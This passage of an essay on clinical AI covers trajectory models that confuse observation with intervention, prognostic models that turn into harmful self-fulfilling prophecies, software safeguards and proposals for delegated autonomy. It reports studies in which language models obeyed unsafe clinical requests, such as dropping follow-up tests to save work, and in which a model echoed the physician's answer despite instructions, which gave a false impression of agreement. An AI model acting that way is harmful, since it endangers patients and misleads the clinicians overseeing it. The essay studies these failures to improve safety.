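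*Shaking the foundations* (2021), a paper on sequence models that choose actions, describes the general error. A model that treats an action as an observation uses it to infer the hidden circumstances in which people usually take that action. When somebody intervenes from outside, which do-notation distinguishes from observation, the action carries no such information, and the model should change only its expectations about what comes afterwards.

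This example uses invented numbers to show the error. Some heart-failure patients are sicker than others in ways the coded record does not show. The second diuretic helps both groups, but doctors give it mostly to the sicker patients.

| | Sicker patients | More stable patients |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission risk with the second diuretic | 21% | 6% |
| Readmission risk without it | 30% | 8% |
| Share of the patients who take it | 80% | 20% |
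| Share of the patients who do not | 20% | 80% |

With the drug in her record, the forecast is 0.8 × 21% + 0.2 × 6% = 18%. When the software deletes the drug, the model continues the record as if she came from the group that does not take it, and the forecast becomes 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 8%, or about 12%. The software then reports that stopping the diuretic would lower her risk by a third. But stopping the drug does not make her more stable, so the mix has to stay at 80 to 20, and her risk would rise to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 8%, or about 26%. Ten times as many records would make the simulation's estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Records that captured what the doctors saw could help. Feng and colleagues mention informal judgements of frailty and family preferences among the things that doctors act on and often do not chart.

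In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They trained a trajectory model on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients in Massachusetts. It forecast as well as the best of 144 models they had trained for the specific tasks, with a mean AUROC of 0.836 against 0.834. They then wrote drug orders into patients' records and compared the simulated futures with futures in which the software blocked those drugs.

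For patients with too much potassium in the blood, insulin is a right treatment and potassium chloride is a wrong one. Insulin raised the simulated chance that the next potassium result would be back below a set limit by 1.8 percentage points, and potassium chloride raised it by 1.3 points. For patients with low blood sugar, insulin (the wrong treatment) improved the forecast about as much as sugar did. Norepinephrine, which doctors give to raise blood pressure, slightly lowered the simulated chance that the next blood pressure would be adequate. In all four scenarios with a right and an opposite treatment, the opposite one did not make the forecast worse. Lyu and colleagues point out that doctors never record much of their reasoning, such as a judgement that a damaged blood sample has produced a falsely high potassium result. A doctor who gives potassium after a high reading may well have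 had such a reason.

The same model reproduced all four side effects that the researchers had specified in advance, including low blood sugar after insulin, and its forecasts barely changed with a stomach drug that should have had no effect on them. Confounding distorts side effects less because doctors rarely prescribe a drug for them. This makes the failure more dangerous in practice, because a clinician who tested the simulator on a few known side effects would come to trust it and then use it to predict the drug's intended effect, where it is weakest.

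Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, found a similar mixture with a smaller model. They inserted drugs into hospital timelines in ten comparisons of 500 patients each. Four effects were in the direction pharmacology predicts, two matched the circumstances in which doctors give the drug, and four were wrong. Insulin, for instance, was associated with higher blood sugar. When they scrambled the order of events in patients' histories, the correct effect of steroids on blood sugar fell by half but the false effect of insulin stayed about the same, which suggests that the model had learned it as a general association in the data.

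*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this view. It compared the effects simulated by a model, HealthFormer, with 41 results from randomised trials. The simulated effect had the right direction in all 41 and fell within the trial's confidence interval in 30. HealthFormer did much better than the two hospital models, possibly because of its training data. It learned from a research cohort of more than 15,000 people who came for scheduled visits, and the 667 kinds of measurement in the data describe a person's condition far more fully than billing codes do.

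But predicting the right direction of effect for a treatment that works is a fairly easy test. Lyu and colleagues' model also passed it for insulin, and only the potassium chloride comparison exposed the problem. HealthFormer also predicted how individuals' results changed over six months in a nutrition trial, with an average correlation of 0.64, but it used diet logs, glucose readings and interim measurements from those same six months. With only the information available at the start, when a doctor has to choose a treatment, the correlation was 0.39. HealthFormer's results are a good reason to keep working on such simulators, but they do not justify relying on one that learned from coded hospital records.

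Some developers already choose not to simulate changes of treatment. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) changed the age and blood results of COVID-19 patients in Tokyo and simulated the following week. They left treatments unchanged because, they said, simulating such changes needs proper causal modelling. When they raised a marker of inflammation, simulated deaths went up, and so did simulated prescriptions of the antiviral drug remdesivir, which shows that the simulator had also learned how doctors prescribe. Fan and colleagues, reviewing models of this kind, conclude that clinicians can consider comparisons between simulated treatments but should not treat them as validated recommendations.

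### A harmful forecast can stay accurate

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a forecast can lead to bad treatment without becoming less accurate, so a hospital that checks only accuracy could miss the harm. They call a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if using it makes a group of patients worse off while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

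Their example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new rule they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to it.

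Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70% survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 50% survive six months with treatment and 30% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learned to predict 70% survival for the first group and 50% for the second. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

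| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast of survival | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Survivors when everyone was treated | 350 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Survivors under the new rule | 350 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

The rule causes 100 more deaths. With only two possible forecasts, the AUROC is ½ + ½ × (share of survivors with the higher forecast − share of the dead with the higher forecast). It is ½ + ½ × (350/600 − 150/400), or 0.60, before the change and ½ + ½ × (350/500 − 150/500), or 0.70, afterwards. The model now separates survivors from the dead better because the hospital has stopped treating the patients for whom the model predicted a poor outcome. A quality report that listed only the AUROC would show an improvement.

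Calibration would reveal the change here, since the model predicts 50% survival for the fast group and only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in general, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, then either it has changed nobody's treatment or it has changed treatment only where that makes no difference to the outcome. We should therefore expect calibration to drop after doctors start using a useful model as well as a harmful one. Retraining on the newest data, the obvious repair, would make matters worse in the radiotherapy example. The new model would correctly predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would take this as confirmation that treating them is futile.

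A model can also become less accurate because it helps patients. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a readmission risk of 40% and another 500 a risk of 10%, and the hospital sends nurses to the first group, which halves their risk. Readmissions fall from 250 to 150, but the AUROC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, because the two groups' risks are now closer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, calls this a self-negating feedback loop. If the hospital withdrew the model because its accuracy had declined, readmissions would return to 250.

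The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so a change in AUROC is not a direct measure of harm or benefit there. Within the simple case, van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments produced harmful self-fulfilling prophecies with ordinary treatment effects. The conditions are not unusual. Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, and the 2026 review gives the example of a mortality model that leads clinicians to offer supportive care instead of life-saving care. A trajectory model that showed death as a patient's most common course could easily have the same effect.

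Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by randomly giving some clinicians access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have access. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is weaker, because other things in the hospital change over the same period.

### What an ordinary forecast is still good for

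Defenders of ordinary forecasts have three main replies. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, were answering a different article, which had called non-causal models possibly futile and possibly harmful. Their points apply here too.

They observe that much of medicine needs a prognosis for purposes other than choosing a treatment. Patients want to know what to expect, and researchers need to select participants for trials. Van Geloven and colleagues themselves suggest in their preprint that ordinary models be limited to psychological support and care planning. This reply seems right for the 18%. A ward manager can add up such risks to estimate how many beds she will need next month, if care then resembles care in the data. The woman's doctor can tell her that about one in five or six patients like her comes back.

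It is hard to use a forecast only to tell patients what to expect, because that conversation often turns into one about what to do. Van Geloven and colleagues quote a remark from 1987 that prognosis "cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". A patient who hears that she will probably die within the year may refuse a treatment that would have prevented her death. Wording can reduce this risk, and Van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to tell users the treatment conditions under which each prediction holds. In this case the screen might read: "18% of similar patients were readmitted within 30 days. Most of them had a clinic visit in the first two weeks."

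The second reply is that high risk can rightly prompt closer attention. A high risk under current care means the usual treatment is not enough, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that such patients should get extra care if it is known to help on average. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. A high score can lead clinicians to assess the person further, see them more often or treat their drug use.

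This works because it only adds to current care. A phone call on day 3 would do the woman little harm even if the 18% were wrong. The asthma patients show that a low risk under current care does not justify less care. In a hospital with a fixed number of nurses, however, extra visits for high-risk patients may mean fewer of the visits that kept other patients' risk low. The reply also weakens as the extra treatment becomes riskier. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review of models in neurology, accepts risk as a guide to monitoring but notes that a high risk does not show that a particular therapy will help the patient. Some people are at high risk for reasons that no available drug can change. The forecast can therefore justify the phone call, but not an extra dose of diuretic without separate evidence that the dose would help.

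The most ambitious reply is to combine the forecast with trial results. A randomised trial gives a drug's average effect, the model gives the patient's own risk without the drug, and her risk with it can be calculated from the two. Suppose her untreated risk is 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and a trial found that the drug multiplies the odds by 0.7. Her odds with the drug are then 0.175, a risk of about 15%.

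Van Geloven and colleagues would not reject this in principle, and two of them have helped to develop it. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from a model in which the statistician fixes the drug's coefficient at the value from trials instead of estimating it from the data. They say the trial's effect must apply to the patients in question, and it must be an effect for people with the same predictors as those in the model, since an average over everybody can introduce bias. The baseline must also be an untreated risk. If the 15% in the example already included the drug and the software multiplied the odds by 0.7 again, it would report 11%.

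Repeat visits can cause that kind of double counting even in a careful model. A man with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts a blood-pressure drug, and at his next visit the reading is 130. The model now lowers his risk once for the drug and again for the better reading, even though the drug caused the better reading. Sperrin and colleagues propose to keep using 140, the last value before treatment. For several treatments at once, they propose a two-part model, with an ordinary forecast at the first visit and a causal component for every change after it. On the records of 4 million people in Britain, the two-part model had an average calibration error of 0.001, compared with 0.005 for a version that relied on fixed causal effects throughout. The two-part model depends on knowing which risk factors each treatment acts through, and on readings from a first visit whose timing is arbitrary.

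This reply largely succeeds for statins and blood-pressure drugs, which have been tested in many large trials, and a tool built this way makes predictions under intervention rather than ordinary forecasts. It works less well for a 71-year-old with both heart failure and kidney disease, because trials often have strict entry criteria and may have excluded people like her. Where no suitable trial exists, developers have to estimate the effect from patient records, and confounding can bias those estimates. The reply also doesn't work for the system's exploratory hypotheses. If nobody has tested what happens when patients like her stop a second diuretic, there is no trial result to combine with her 18%.

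## The view that the software itself must prevent misuse

The maker could add a warning that nobody has tested the hypothesis about the diuretic. Many safety engineers would expect the warning to fail, because the woman's doctor may have seen the same words under dozens of other hypotheses that week and has four more patients to send home before the evening. They would rather keep the hypothesis off the doctor's screen, or at least make sure that no software can turn it into an order.

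### Why safety engineers distrust warnings

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, assume that even careful, well-trained people will keep making mistakes, so the equipment has to allow for them. The *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), sorts the measures a hospital can take after an accident by strength. The stronger ones include interlocks and other forcing functions, which make a wrong action impossible or require a right one first. Software changes and checklists are intermediate. The weaker ones include warnings, training, new policies and double checks. A clinician's review of an output is a kind of double check, so this ranking puts the safeguard that US law relies on in the same group as a warning label. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2022) ranks measures similarly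 and notes that hospitals often rely on those meant to improve human performance, although these are the least effective at preventing errors.

Clinicians' review of software output can become less reliable as the software improves. AHRQ describes a "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians become less watchful because the AI rarely makes errors, and then miss the few it does make. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the human-factors researcher Raj Ratwani describes a study in which physicians missed an error in an AI-written message 75% of the time, and concludes that people are generally poor at this kind of task. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) proposes designs that would make vigilance more effective.

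It is less certain that hurried people follow whatever the software suggests. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, but performance was worse under pressure. The comparison is rough because there were only 38 such reversals, but it suggests that haste may make these mistakes more serious without making them more common.

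### Cutting the path from output to order

The most reliable technical block is to give the system read-only access to the hospital's records and no connection to order entry, the software in which clinicians prescribe drugs and request tests. The rule that gives an extra dose of diuretic to every patient above 15% could not then run automatically, whether or not anyone was paying attention.

A block within the software does not stop a person from acting on its output. A nurse can read a score of 18% on the screen and give the dose under the standing order. Another program can also act on the scores if the hospital copies them into a database every hour and allows that program to place orders. The maker therefore also needs to list the programs that may read the outputs and have the system refuse requests from all others. This restriction matters more as hospitals adopt software agents that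 place orders.

Restricting access to the scores has its own gaps. If a doctor pastes a score into a clinical note, every program that reads notes has it. The restriction can also obstruct harmless uses such as bed planning, although a ward manager doesn't need individual scores for that. If her 24 patients have an average readmission risk of 18%, the software can give her only the total, about four expected readmissions, which nobody can use to decide a patient's treatment.

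Read-only access does little to prevent misuse of causal hypotheses, because a doctor who reads one can stop a drug herself in a few seconds. The software can instead keep the hypotheses in a research workspace, a separate application that ward staff don't open during their work and that describes groups rather than named patients. A researcher might read that stopping a second diuretic was associated with fewer readmissions among people with heart failure and kidney disease. She could then look for confounding or plan a trial, with no patient waiting for her decision.

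The case for separating hypotheses is stronger when a language model wrote them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, so automation bias may amplify the model's lapses in causal reasoning. The separation can still fail when the researcher is also a ward doctor and remembers what she read, or when someone presents a hypothesis at a department meeting without its caveats.

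The workspace also removes the hypothesis about the painkiller, which the doctor ought to see. But she doesn't need an exploratory system for that, because an ordinary alert can compare the painkiller's label with her patient's kidney tests.

### Leaving out the treatment ranking

A list of treatments sorted by predicted outcome looks like advice, even if the maker labels it as something else. One safeguard is to show the patient's information and the forecast without ranking or recommending treatments. Doctors may not welcome this. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 physicians about a system for treating injured children, and 17 wanted it to recommend interventions.

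The researchers then compared the two designs in an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six health systems. Each participant heard spoken reports on 12 simulated patients, most of them chosen because the right decision was unclear, and had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide. For three patients, they had no AI support. For another three, a display collected the findings and marked the abnormal ones during the report. For the remaining six, the same display added risk predictions and recommendations at the end. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a quarter of them wrong.

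After excluding one participant who had technical trouble, they had 816 decisions to analyse.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information plus recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information plus recommendation against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Only the display with recommendations was clearly better than no support, which counts against this block. But the direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive, and part of the difference may be chance. The two displays worked identically until the report ended, yet the final answers participants chose before then were correct 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% in the other. The 64% figure excludes wrong answers that participants corrected after seeing a recommendation,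 but there were only 16 such corrections.

The wrong recommendations did little damage, since participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice after seeing them. Most had decided before any advice appeared, and in a third of the decisions they had already moved on to the next patient. A late recommendation that is right three times in four seems fairly safe in this setting. But nobody knows how often the system's causal hypotheses are right, so the result does not justify ranking treatments by them.

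This block fails mainly when clinicians work out a recommendation for themselves. One physician told Mastrianni and colleagues in an interview that a "medium risk" label would raise the question "is it recommended, or is it not?"

### Declining to answer for unfamiliar patients

A trajectory model will produce a forecast for any record, however strange. An input check runs first and withholds the forecast if the record is unlike those the model learned from. One way to do this uses the probabilities the model gave to the events already in the record. For a record of n tokens, the software calculates

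S = −(1/n) × Σ log p(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

which is the quantity that training made small, averaged over one patient. If S is higher than for 99% of the patients in the validation data, the screen shows no forecast and gives the reason. A patient with a rare metabolic disease and an unusual combination of drugs would probably fail this check.

A statistical test that flags improbable records would miss the woman whose earlier admissions were at another hospital. Her record looks like that of a heart-failure patient who stays well, and the model assigns such records a high probability. To detect the gap, the software has to check for expected entries that are missing, such as a heart scan for someone diagnosed with heart failure. A question at the top of the screen about recent stays in other hospitals might identify more such patients than any statistical test.

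AI systems that write text need input checks too. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the health system's chief AI officer called for tools that can "spot dubious input", because a single misleading phrase could lead to a confident wrong answer.

A strict check withholds a lot of useful output. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease. It assesses whether it has found enough evidence and, if not, searches again. Within three rounds, it found enough by its own standard for only 2,207 of 4,855 questions (45.5%). If it withheld answers to the rest, dermatologists would get no answer more than half the time. Even on the questions that passed the check, the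 version built on GPT-5 was wrong 7% of the time.

The check and the doctor's review also affect each other. If the check withholds a share b of the falsely low forecasts, the earlier formula becomes

P₁ = w × (1 − b) × (1 − c).

If, as before, errors occur in 1 in 100 discharges (w) and clinicians catch 80% of those they see (c), a check that withholds half of the errors lowers P₁ from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The hospital group in the earlier example would expect two serious injuries a year instead of four. But if clinicians become less careful because they see fewer mistakes, and c falls to 60%, P₁ returns to 1 in 500. A maker who wants to claim that the check lowers P₁ therefore has to measure c again after installing it.

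### Showing uncertainty and missing data

A milder safeguard than blocking the forecast is to show it with reasons for doubt, such as the model's usual accuracy and any gaps in the patient's record. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested cues about accuracy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly divided 72 physicians with training in AI into two groups. Everyone worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors planted by the researchers. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher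 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. One of the three models was GPT-5.1, which had written the recommendations, so the ratings were not fully independent.

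This is good evidence that cues can help, although the true effect could be small. Physicians in the treatment group saw both cues, so the result does not show which one mattered. The main outcome was a score for each physician's overall reasoning, which did not directly measure how often physicians accepted a planted error. The plan also allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, far more time than a ward doctor has.

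Such a light would be harder to build for a trajectory forecast. A second language model can detect a flawed diagnosis because the case description contains evidence against it. But a second trajectory model given the same incomplete record would probably produce the same false 5%, so the light would be green.

Showing supporting evidence can backfire. In another part of their study, Chanda and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the assistant, and in only 8 of 23 where at least one source seemed to. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been the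 more plausible ones. Still, a citation under the diuretic hypothesis could easily make it more dangerous.

Explanations carry a similar risk. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A maker should probably prioritise information that helps a doctor doubt the forecast, such as "no data from hospitals outside the network". Doctors may not ask for this information, as only 3 of the 19 physicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' survey wanted to see how well the model performs.

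### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. To counter this, the software can hide the forecast until the doctor has entered her own estimate or plan, so that it serves as a second opinion.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. One group of 27 could see the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The software could also produce a table showing where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.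 Graders scored every answer without knowing which group it came from.

| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with the AI than with ordinary resources, whether they saw its analysis before or after giving their own judgement, and the overall difference between the two orders was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Asking for the physician's judgement first therefore had no measurable benefit in this trial. However, the AI was usually right, which made seeing its advice early an advantage, and the researchers planted no errors in its answers, so the trial provides little evidence about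 which order better protects physicians from bad advice. Among physicians who used the AI as a second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw its analysis and fell in 12.

The trial also showed that this block can fail. Six of the 43 physicians who had to answer first did not follow the procedure in every case, and some pasted in the case without their own answers, even with a facilitator available. Staff on a busy ward would probably skip the step more often, or type any number to reach the forecast.

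The other failure was the AI's tendency to repeat the physician's answer when it received that answer along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. This happened even though the AI had instructions to disregard the physician's answer. Copying the physician's answer is worse than offering no second opinion, because it gives a false impression of agreement.

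A trajectory model can have the same fault, because a worried doctor's request for a lactate test can itself raise the forecast. She may then take the rise as independent support for her worry. The software should compute the forecast from the record as it stood before she began her assessment, and show it to her only after she has finished.

### Safety reminders for language models

If a language model writes the hypotheses or drafts discharge plans, the maker can also add safety instructions to its prompt. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a study led from the Mount Sinai health system in New York, tested this on 20 models. Each model received a short case with an unsafe request and chose among four actions, two harmful and two safe. Some prompts added pressure, such as an order from a senior doctor or a promise to take the blame. Some also included one of three short reminders.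 According to Omar in the study's supplement, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, the reminders were to follow policy and the law, to choose the action with less immediate risk, or to verify identity and consent, and to escalate when in doubt.

The researchers adapted 100 of the 601 cases from real discharge plans, and these closely resemble the woman's situation. In one, the plan calls for blood tests and a follow-up visit within a week, but someone who wants to reduce workload asks the model not to arrange them.

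| Cases | Harmful choices without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 501 invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 cases from real discharge plans | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The overall figures include five invented cases for every real one, so they understate the problem for discharge planning. Even with the reminder, the models agreed to something unsafe in about a quarter of discharge-planning cases. In the invented cases, a neutral prompt with no pressure and no reminder still led to a harmful choice almost 10% of the time. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that 19 of the 20 models improved with reminders. When the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of these sets, so one safe answer in a test does not show that the next will be safe.

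A reminder takes little effort to add, and a maker should include one. But it works much like a warning label, addressed to a language model instead of a person. If an action would cause serious harm, the model should not have the means to carry it out.

### Thresholds as hidden treatment rules

Even with all of these blocks in place, the software can still display a number. Suppose the maker has removed the ranking, the hypotheses and the connection to order entry, so that the screen shows only a readmission risk, in red if it is above 15%. The hospital can still have nurses give every "red" patient the extra dose of diuretic. The risk score then determines who gets the drug, even though the software never names a treatment. The radiotherapy rule used a forecast of survival in the same way.

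A threshold contains an assumption about how well the treatment works. Let r be the patient's risk of readmission without the extra treatment, B the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise be readmitted, and H the harm of treating someone who would not. The expected gain from treating her is

r × B − (1 − r) × H,

which is positive when r is above H / (B + H). A threshold of 15% is therefore correct only if B is about 5.7 times H. For a phone call, which does almost no harm, B might be 50 times H, and the right threshold would be about 2%. For an extra diuretic in someone with weak kidneys, B and H might be equal, and then the threshold should be 50%. If the treatment doesn't work, B is zero or negative and no threshold is right. Whoever chose 15% for the red colour may not have thought about any of this, and an ordinary forecast contains no information about B. The displayed 18%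 is not r either, because it is a prediction under current care.

The maker can discourage such rules. The screen can show numbers without colours or risk categories. If a hospital wants an alert at a particular level, the software can require an administrator to first enter the action it should trigger and the evidence that the action helps. This would stop the careless cases, but no software feature could stop someone from writing "over 15%: extra dose" on a whiteboard.

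Logging can at least reveal such a rule. A useful log records each forecast, the model version, any missing-data warning, who opened the forecast and what they ordered next. Suppose 12% of patients with a displayed risk of 14% got the extra dose, compared with 60% of those at 16%. A two-point difference in risk can't explain that gap, so staff are almost certainly using a threshold. If the software can return different figures for the same record, the log should also include repeated runs, because a clinician could rerun the simulation until the figure fell below 15%.

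A log prevents nothing if nobody reads it, and it may encourage clinicians to follow bad advice. In interviews by Mastrianni and colleagues, physicians worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, especially if the health record preserved it. A doctor who expects a lawyer to read the log has a reason to do what the system suggests. Keeping the safety log separate from the patient's chart might ease this worry, though a court might still be able to obtain it.

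### The complaint that blocks hide information and add work

Critics of this view can cite the same trials. Recommendations improved decisions about injured children, and the physicians who were shown the AI's answers first went on to choose better next steps. With Chanda and colleagues' assistant, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. If the maker hid the outputs to prevent those 23 errors, the 110 corrections would be lost too.

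This complaint is strong for well-tested recommendations and weak for exploratory hypotheses, because its strength depends on how often the output is right when the clinician is wrong. The physicians in that study accepted correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The advice helped overall because there were 171 cases where only the advice was right and 48 where only the physician was. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors make the right choice about a second diuretic 90% of the time and that the system's hypotheses are right half the time, regardless of what the doctor thinks. In 1,000 choices, only the hypothesis would be right in 50 and only the doctor would be right in 450. If doctors responded as those physicians did, the hypotheses would correct about 32 choices and spoil about 159.

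Clinicians also disagree about what they want. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 had ignored them. Some liked having a check on their thinking, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance or might bias them.

The complaint that safeguards add work is harder to answer. BMJ Future Health (2026) observes that the usual form of oversight gives an extra task to clinicians who are already short of time and attention. Some technical blocks do the same. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who answered first took 92 seconds longer per case, excluding those who had not followed the procedure. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that adds about half an hour. Mastrianni and colleagues cite ophthalmologists who disliked a system that made them justify certain decisions. They also cite earlier studies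 in which people who had to decide first became less likely to accept AI advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Read-only access, a list of permitted programs and a separate research workspace each block a path to misuse and take almost none of the clinician's time. They do mean more work for the maker and the hospital's technical staff, which fits ISMP's observation that the most effective measures are also the hardest to introduce. None of these trials tested these safeguards, so the case for them rests on experience with other hazards and on the fact that software cannot send an order through a connection it does not have. Requiring doctors to make their own judgement first is worth the extra minute and a half only where a wrong answer could change a patient's treatment, for example where a mistakenly low forecast might lead a doctor to cancel a clinic visit.

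## The view that some treatment decisions should be handed to software

Asking for a doctor's judgement first takes a minute and a half when a doctor is available. At night, one junior doctor may cover three wards, and any order that needs her approval waits until she is free. Some researchers, companies and officials believe that for certain decisions, this wait does more harm than the mistakes she would catch. They would let software carry out those decisions within fixed limits, without a clinician approving each case.

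### When waiting for approval does harm

Clinicians are scarce, and patients go without care while they wait. Since January 2026, Utah has been testing an AI system that renews prescriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that state officials defended the test as a way to cut costs, prevent gaps in medication and relieve doctors, particularly in rural areas. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, a founder of Doctronic, which runs the system, attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines. He attributes about 30% of that problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. Even if both figures are right, easier renewals would prevent fewer than 30% of these deaths, because some patients who receive the pills would still not take them.

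Clinicians are also inconsistent. Doctronic's physicians reviewed the system's early renewals, and when one wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician usually disagreed. Adding a clinician does not always improve the answer, either. In Everett and colleagues' trial with written cases, the AI alone scored 87%, slightly higher than the physicians who worked with it.

A simple inequality shows when approval is worth the wait. Let e be the share of the software's proposed actions that are wrong, c (as before) the share of errors that clinicians catch, H the average harm of a wrong action and D the average harm of waiting for approval. Approval does more good than harm only if

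e × c × H > D.

Suppose that 1 in 100 renewals is wrong, clinicians catch 80% of the errors, and a wrong renewal does 50 times as much harm as the wait for approval. The approval step then prevents 0.01 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.4 times as much harm as the wait causes, so patients would be better off without it. If a wrong dose of diuretic does 1,000 times as much harm as the wait, and the other numbers stay the same, approval prevents 8 times as much harm as the wait causes, and the doctor should approve each dose. These numbers are invented, and for most decisions nobody has measured the real ones. But the inequality shows why the argument for removing approval gets stronger as software improves. The error rate e falls, and the share of errors caught, c, may fall too as clinicians stop expecting errors.

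Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that an AI system act alone on cases that meet set criteria and only assist the clinician on the rest. They expect this to perform better overall than existing ways of combining people and AI, and possibly to save review time.

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Fortune that decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk because medicine requires judgement, context and accountability. The inequality also omits how widely an error can spread. A doctor who misjudges diuretics harms her own patients, whereas a faulty software update can repeat one mistake in every hospital that installs it, before anyone has seen enough cases to notice. Hospitals could not predict this from the average error rate of last year's version.

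### Five levels of autonomy

"Autonomous" can describe anything from a reminder to a machine that manages a patient for weeks. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a proposal in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, divides this range into five levels. The examples here apply those levels to the woman with heart failure.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
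| A0 | Informational support | The screen shows her weight, kidney tests and current drugs |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software suggests an extra dose of diuretic |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the order, and her doctor releases it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software orders one extra dose by itself if her tests are within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software adjusts her diuretics from day to day |

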